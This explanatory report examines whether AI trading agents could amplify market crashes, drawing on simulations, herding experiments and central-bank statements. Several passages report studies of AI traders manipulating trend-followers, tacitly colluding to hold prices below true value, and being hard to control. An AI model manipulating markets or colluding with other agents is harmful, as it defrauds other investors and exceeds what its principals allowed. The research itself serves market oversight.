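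In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January, the market fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening. When trading resumed, it reached the 7 percent limit within about two minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four days of trading. Nobody can know how far prices would have fallen that day without the rule.

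The 2010 safeguard gave traders less reason to rush. It triggered when a chain of stop-loss orders threatened to push the price through a thin market, rather than at a fixed daily fall that everyone could see approaching. It also lasted only five seconds, so traders caught in it lost little.

### The runs that nobody investigates

Nobody has yet established a case from 2026 in which AI agents destabilized a market by reacting to the effects of their own decisions. This is only weak evidence that they are safe, because such a case would be difficult to identify. Account records like those Kirilenko and colleagues used show who traded, but not whether an order came from a person, a formula or a language model. Aldrich and colleagues note that investigators of the 2010 crash lacked the specifications of the programs trading that day. Specifications might not be enough for AI agents, since identical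 agents made different choices in repeated runs of the Beer Game. An investigator would also need a record of what each agent had read and how it had responded.

The older cases are limited in a different way because they don't show how often such programs fail. People investigated them because something spectacular had happened, but a pricing program that keeps prices sensible gives nobody a reason to write a report. Suppose researchers found ten runaway prices like the fly book's. The failure rate would be 1 percent if a thousand sellers had used similar programs, but one in a million if ten million had.

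Even the flash crash studies compare the crash with only a few days when none occurred. The high-frequency traders followed the same pattern on the three days before the crash without causing one. Aldrich and colleagues also looked at 9 August 2011, when message traffic on the Chicago exchange set a record. Prices followed a similar path in the same hour of the afternoon, apart from the sudden plunge and rebound. Heavy automated trading in a nervous market therefore does not always produce a flash crash, but these days are too few to estimate how often it does. Kyle and Obizhaeva chose their five crashes because the size of the sales later became public, so their comparison leaves out large sales that caused no crash.

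Case reports can also miss failures. Eisen doubted that his lab had found the only such price spiral, and he could recognize this one because the price was absurd. If the two multipliers had raised the price by 0.1 percent a day instead of 27 percent, it would have risen 44 percent in a year, and probably nobody would have asked why. To estimate how common such loops are, researchers would need pricing records from a random sample of sellers, including those whose prices never attracted attention.

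## Simulated markets and official assessments: what is expected of many AI agents

AI agents do not yet manage enough money for anyone to observe how they would behave together in a crash. Researchers therefore build artificial markets, and central banks reason from limited data, past crises and early simulations. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) presents one of the most detailed of these markets, in which AI agents manage household savings by forming views on stocks, choosing investments, checking risk and trading on clients' behalf.

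### How the simulated agents invest

The simulated market contains 20 large US stocks and runs in daily steps. Agents hold 5 percent of the market in the baseline and between 1 and 15 percent in other runs. The underlying returns are historical, from 1990 to 2022, reshuffled in blocks averaging 20 days, and the agents' trades then move prices.

Each client normally keeps between 30 and 90 percent of their wealth in stocks. An agent reconsiders which stocks to favour only when the client talks to it. The chance that the client does so is 10 percent after a day when the market hasn't moved and 55 percent after a move of three standard deviations.

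A risk check runs every day, whether or not the client asks for one. Half the agents have a volatility target, which makes them sell when prices fluctuate too much. For a client with 60 percent in stocks, the limit is 12 percent annual volatility. If the agent's estimate rises to 16 percent, it multiplies the stock holding by 12/16, cutting it to 45 percent. Thirty percent of the agents have a drawdown rule. They halve the client's holdings when the portfolio falls 15 percent below its peak and restore them once the loss has shrunk to 7.5 percent.

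The agents in Kohli's simulation follow fixed rules and use no language model. Kohli sets the correlation between their opinions about stocks to a level that other researchers measured in real language models.

### Why a million clients can act like two

Each agent's opinion has a part that all AI models share, a part specific to one provider's model and a part specific to the client. Let h be the client's part as a share of the total variance, and ρ the share of the rest that all models have in common. Let H be the probability that two randomly chosen clients use the same provider. However many clients there are, their opinions vary together as if they came from only this many independent investors:

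1 / [(1 − h) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × H)]

Kohli takes a ρ of 0.48 from the experiment in which Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same trading scenarios. One provider had 80.5 percent of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, which makes H about 0.66. With an h of 0.4, the formula gives 2.0 investors. Spreading clients evenly over an unlimited number of providers would raise the number only to 3.5.

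The weakest number here is h, for which Kohli cites no measurement. The table shows how much depends on it.

| Client-specific share of opinions (h) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investors, current chatbot shares | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 12.1 |
| Independent investors, unlimited equal providers | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 20.8 |

### Selling that leads to more selling

Kohli derives the same multiplier for automated selling as for portfolio insurance, 1/(1 − loop gain). Here the loop gain is the product of the agents' share of the market, the fraction of their wealth that follows a selling rule, the percentage they sell for each 1 percent fall in price, and the effect of those sales on prices.

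The insured fund in the previous section sold 1.2 percent of its value for each 1 percent fall. Suppose agents hold 10 percent of the market, half of that money follows the same rule, and selling 1 percent of the market lowers prices by 5 percent. The loop gain is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 1.2 × 5, or 0.3, and an initial fall of 5 percent grows to 7.1 percent. If the agents held a third of the market, the loop gain would reach 1 and the fall would have no limit.

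The main simulation has no such tipping point because the price change is proportional to the square root of the amount sold. Selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far, so a cascade weakens as it grows. Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading pushes down the index over five days, and reports the loss exceeded in the worst 1 percent of periods. That loss was 0.62 percent when agents held 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they held 5 percent and 2.16 percent when they held 15 percent.

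In a harsher version, price changes were proportional to sales and every agent had the selling rules. The loss then rose from 3.1 to 10.5 percent as the agents' share went from 5 to 20 percent. Even then, the estimated loop gain reached only 0.06, enough to enlarge a fall by about 6 percent. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from many agents selling at once on the same volatility figures, rather than from repeated rounds of selling.

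### Changing the selling rules or the opinions

Kohli tried several remedies on identical market histories. The table gives the change in the five-day loss when agents hold 5 percent of the market.

| Remedy | Change in loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% |
| Client-specific share of opinions raised to 0.8 | +6% |
| Large random noise added to each agent's opinions | +12% |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% |
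| Cap on the agents' combined daily trading | −35% |
| Different selling-rule settings for different clients | −52% |
| Spread trades, cap and different settings together | −63% |

More varied opinions didn't help because an agent that starts to favour one stock usually sells another to pay for it. Shared opinions crowd clients into the same stocks but barely change the total amount invested, whereas a risk check triggers the sale of everything at once.

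More individual opinions do slight harm because prices in the model move by the square root of excess buying or selling. Suppose agents sell one unit each of two stocks. With no other orders, each price falls by √1, or 1. But if a shared opinion has already created three units of excess buying in the first stock and three of excess selling in the second, the first price rises by √2 instead of √3, and the second falls by √4 instead of √3. The same sales then lower each price by only about 0.3. When Kohli made price changes proportional to sales, the apparent benefit of shared opinions shrank to a level that chance could explain.

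The case against diversifying providers also depends on what the agents disagree about. In a separate test, Kohli gave some agents a falsely pessimistic view of the market for five days. Having more providers limited the damage when the error affected only one of them. The index fell by 1.05 percent when that provider served 80 percent of agents, but by 0.19 percent when it was one of ten equal providers. When the error affected every provider, the index fell by about 1.2 percent regardless of their shares.

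The best way to change a selling rule depends on what triggers the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, giving clients different settings cut the loss by 65 percent, while slower trading cut it by 19 percent. Agents see the same rise in volatility however slowly they trade, so it helps more if they react at different points. With drawdown rules, slower trading cut the loss by 34 percent, and the 8 percent cut from different settings could be due to chance. Kohli's simplified theory had suggested that slower trading would work better for volatility targets and different settings for drawdown rules, which suggests that a formula alone is not enough to choose a remedy.

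In the model, the combined remedy reduced the loss by 59 to 70 percent under 14 alternative sets of assumptions, at no measurable cost to clients.

Kohli then replayed real crises with agents holding 10 percent of the market. In this model, the danger is a fast crash. The agents deepened the fast crash of 2020, when these stocks fell 39.7 percent, by 8.6 percentage points. With the combined remedy, the extra fall was 2.5 points, although the uncertainty was just as large. In the long decline of 2008, the agents reduced the fall by 1.5 points because they sold early and began buying back before the bottom.

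Nobody knows how many household agents would use such selling rules. The research Kohli cites for the rules describes existing investment strategies, so the shares of one-half and three-tenths are assumptions. Kohli also cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors, in which 62 percent used AI tools for investment decisions and 22 percent to help with their portfolios. Neither figure measures how many let an AI agent sell without asking. The model also leaves out investors who would buy when the agents' selling made stocks cheap. Kohli acknowledges that such investors could reduce the falls, or make them worse by selling first.

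### Traders that learn, and traders that exploit

A simulated trader can also learn its own strategy. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026), Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues trained three types of trader by trial and error on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies. They rewarded an "arbitrageur" for returns with little risk, a "manipulator" for trading often, and a "herd-follower" for holding a coin while its price was rising.

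Herd-followers had the most frequent spells of hourly losses above 2 percent, but these were short. Manipulators had the fewest such spells, but theirs lasted the longest. Arbitrageurs had the most variable returns when they traded, but under one training method they learned to stop trading two of the three coins.

These results describe the traders' own profits and losses. Each type trained alone and its trades never moved a price, so the study can't show that herd-followers cause crashes or that manipulators prolong them. The researchers also built the herding into the reward, ran each pilot version only once, and compared the charts by eye. Their recommendation to regulate particular kinds of behaviour instead of volatility in general may be sensible, but testing it requires a market where trades move prices.

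*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, 2026) adds those effects in a mathematical model where a program sets prices by formula. A market full of trend-followers and a market full of traders who bet on reversals can have the same volatility, trading volume and distribution of returns, and differ only in the order of the returns. If a 2 percent fall tends to bring another 1 percent fall in the first market and a 1 percent rise in the second, falls last longer in the first, although the two markets are equally volatile.

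A regulator could detect the difference by checking whether falls tend to follow falls, but this would be slow if the feedback is weak, because halving its strength relative to the noise quadruples the number of observations needed. The agents in Kohli's simulation would be similarly hard to detect from annual volatility, which was 19.5 percent without them and 19.7 percent when they held 15 percent of the market. Aldridge finds that agents seeking profit join a herd instead of trading against it.

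Some traders can profit by prompting others to follow their trades. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein showing how well-informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate trend-followers, who buy because prices are rising. For example, the speculators might buy a stock until its price rises from $100 to $102. If trend-followers then push it to $106, the speculators can sell to them before it falls back.

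On a chart, this looks like a controller overshooting its target, but the speculators profit from the swing. They would have no reason to accept the usual fixes for accidental oscillation, which are a weaker reaction or a longer averaging period. A fix would have to make the trend-followers less predictable or less responsive, or make the manipulation unprofitable.

Coordination can also make prices less accurate without making them oscillate. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) tests language models in a market where this could happen. In the version with two traders, each is told an asset's true value and instructed to maximize its own profit without seeing the other's orders. If the price moves in proportion to total orders, two traders who maximize their profits independently will push it two-thirds of the way to the true value. If both hold back so that it moves only halfway, each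 earns one-eighth more.

### Experiments in which AI herded less than people

Some of the best evidence against the fear that AI agents will herd comes from Federal Reserve staff. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models in a classic herding experiment that other researchers had run with finance professionals. Traders in such experiments act in turn. Each gets a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did.

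Copying earlier traders can be a mistake. Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth $0 or $100, and each trader gets a hint that is right 70 percent of the time. Two traders buy because their hints point to $100, and the price rises to the asset's new expected value of about $84. A third trader whose hint points to $0 should value the asset at $70, because that hint cancels one of the earlier two. The third trader should therefore sell, even though both earlier traders bought.

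Hansen and Lee found that the AI agents made more rational decisions than people, relying mostly on their private hints instead of market trends. They conclude that wider use of AI advice could mean fewer bubbles. But the result depended on the instructions. Explicit guidance to maximize profit could lead agents to herd when herding is profitable. In other variations, the agents showed some human biases.

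A market experiment that usually produces bubbles and crashes among people supports the same conclusion. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), language models typically traded at prices close to the asset's true value, whether one model played every trader or different models competed. But their final wealth varied less than people's, which suggests that they used more similar strategies.

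These findings are compatible with Kohli's. Herding means ignoring one's own information to copy others, but agents can sell together without copying anyone. In the herding experiment, each trader received a separate hint, so relying on it made decisions more independent. But if a million agents use the same model to read the same news, relying on their own readings makes them sell together.

Buying models from different companies may not prevent this, because the news also affects which models trade. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, built markets with five agents from each of three model families. When they added an explanation to an announcement of layoffs, the Mistral agents traded at 75 percent of opportunities instead of 14 percent. Their share of orders in that round rose from 17.5 to 57.4 percent, although they were still a third of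 the agents. The experiment did not measure the effect on prices.

The outcome also depends on the type of AI. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, studied AI investors deciding whether to withdraw money from a mutual fund, where each may want to leave before the others do. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated well but withdrew too much when there was a risk of default. Language models identified the incentives correctly, but their expectations about what others would do varied more, which made the outcome harder to predict. A regulator who tested only one type could miss the other's weakness.

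Agents that keep retraining on a market they have changed form a slower feedback loop. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) put half of one group of traders on such a system and retrained it twelve times. All three simulated markets settled when the researchers reused the same random events each time to isolate the effect of learning. This is modest evidence that retraining does not always cause cycles, at least at that level of adoption.

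Language models trading real money have already sold in a rush. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) describes a cascade of 438 sales of one cryptocurrency token, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between agents. At that pace, the whole cascade would have taken about 70 minutes. All the agents ran on the same Qwen model and could choose among only 12 tokens. The timing is consistent with herding, but it doesn't show whether agents reacted to one another's sales or separately to the same bad news.

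### What officials infer

The Bank of England's statements on AI trading have become more specific since Hall (2024) examined its risks in the speech *Monsters in the deep?*. Jonathan Hall sits on the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. The news service FIN summarizes the speech as a warning that learning programs could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could conflict with the public good. The warning was hypothetical and came before such programs were in wide use.

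In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Hall named herding and closer links between important markets as possible future risks. The proposed response was to keep monitoring and raise any concerns with the firms first. By November 2026, Hall was warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Theory or simulation supports each of these risks, but Hall presented them as possibilities.

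In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, separated present facts from future risks more clearly (Breeden, 2026). She said, based on an industry review, that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Her warning that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers is an inference. She suggested studying whether agents' goals could include public policy objectives and whether markets need new guardrails. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything an agent does.

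The Bank of England is gathering evidence on this inference. In April it told lawmakers that its tests would focus on herding, and rejected their charge that it was waiting to see what happened, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The main project is a joint one with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It will compare language models with rule-based programs as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike, according to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026). It also aims to test interventions. The project was still under way in late November, so officials' warnings are not yet based on its results.

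The committee's November 2026 assessment draws on new survey data. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports these answers from financial firms:

| How firms use AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people control | 80% |
| To act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| With conditional autonomy | 22% |
| With broad autonomy | 2% |

The figures cover agents used for any purpose, so they do not show how many firms let agents trade. Data support the committee's judgment that agents still have a limited role in the functions on which the financial system depends. The committee also warned, based on reasoning rather than data, that agents could speed up movements of deposits and investments even when each agent works as intended. It asked for safeguards to grow with agents' authority.

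In its discussion of cyber and operational risks, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them. Such incidents show that groups of agents can behave unexpectedly, but they are not evidence of how strongly trading agents would react to a fall in prices.

### Emergency stops for AI trading

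Breeden raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. In September 2026 Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, also called for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

A trading halt stops everyone, whereas switching off the AI agents leaves people free to trade but removes any agents that were buying. If most agents depend on one provider, switching off its model could leave clients with half-finished trades and nobody to manage them.

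Kohli's simulation offers some evidence on both approaches. Every run included a trading halt if the market fell by 7 percent in a day, but the agents still caused losses because a drop of 1 or 2 percent over five days is too small to trigger it. The trading cap takes effect earlier, limiting agents to 10 percent of a day's trading volume once they account for more than 20 percent. Used alone, this cap applied on 14.6 percent of days, but on only 0.7 percent when agents also traded more slowly and had different settings. A tighter cap reduced losses more but applied on over half of days, which makes it an ordinary trading limit rather than an emergency measure.

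Such a cap requires knowing how much the agents are trading in total. Kohli proposes that investment platforms combine encrypted totals and add random noise to protect individual clients. The noise made no difference to the cap with 10 million clients, but with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, false alarms triggered the cap on an extra 23 percent of days.

Some evidence also bears on the choice between hard limits and better instructions. *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (2026) cites Cho and colleagues' finding that structural changes control herding among language models better than prompt instructions do. It also cites a comparison in live markets in which an agent's design affected its behaviour more than the choice of model did. Both findings come from real language models and fit Kohli's result that selling rules matter more than providers.

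### What would make a simulation persuasive

A persuasive simulation would use delays measured in real systems, including the time agents take to reason, clients take to approve trades and brokers take to execute them. It would also include how much delays vary from client to client. Kohli compared the agents with older automated advisers that held the same opinions but reviewed each client once every 21 trading days, on staggered dates. At 5 percent of the market, the agents' losses were 1.8 times those of the older advisers, though with a wide margin of error. If some clients take a minute to approve a sale and others take a week, their sales may spread out as they did with staggered reviews.

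Researchers would also need to measure how strongly agents react. They could give an agent the same portfolio and news many times, change only the size of the latest price fall, and record how much it sells. They would need to vary the instructions too, because a single average for "AI agents" would hide large differences. In the trading system with the 438-sale cascade, agents traded in 2.8 to 16.8 percent of their decisions, depending on a setting that users controlled.

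A simulated market should include people as well as AI agents. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) argues for treating the market as part of what an agent learns, because other traders' actions set the prices it learns from. Suppose that for each 1 percent fall in prices, agents sell stocks worth 0.3 percent of their wealth and people buy stocks worth 0.1 percent of theirs. If net sales of 1 percent of the market lower prices by 5 percent, the agents' share of total wealth determines whether a fall shrinks or grows.

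| Agents' share of wealth | 10% | 25% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop gain | −0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Final fall after an initial 5% fall | 3.8% | 5% | 10% | 50% |

A pilot in which agents made up 10 percent of the market would suggest that the market was safe, while a simulation without people would suggest it was bound to fail. People might also react differently as agents became more common. Investors who expect automated selling may wait for lower prices before they buy, and so do less to support prices.

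A simulation that met these conditions would still need to be checked against a real event. The 438-sale cascade is a good candidate because its operators know the model, the users' settings and the time of each sale. Researchers could start a simulation from the conditions just before the cascade and see whether the agents sell as quickly as the real ones did. They could then run it again with the agents unable to see one another's effect on the price, to find out how much of the rapid selling came from feedback.
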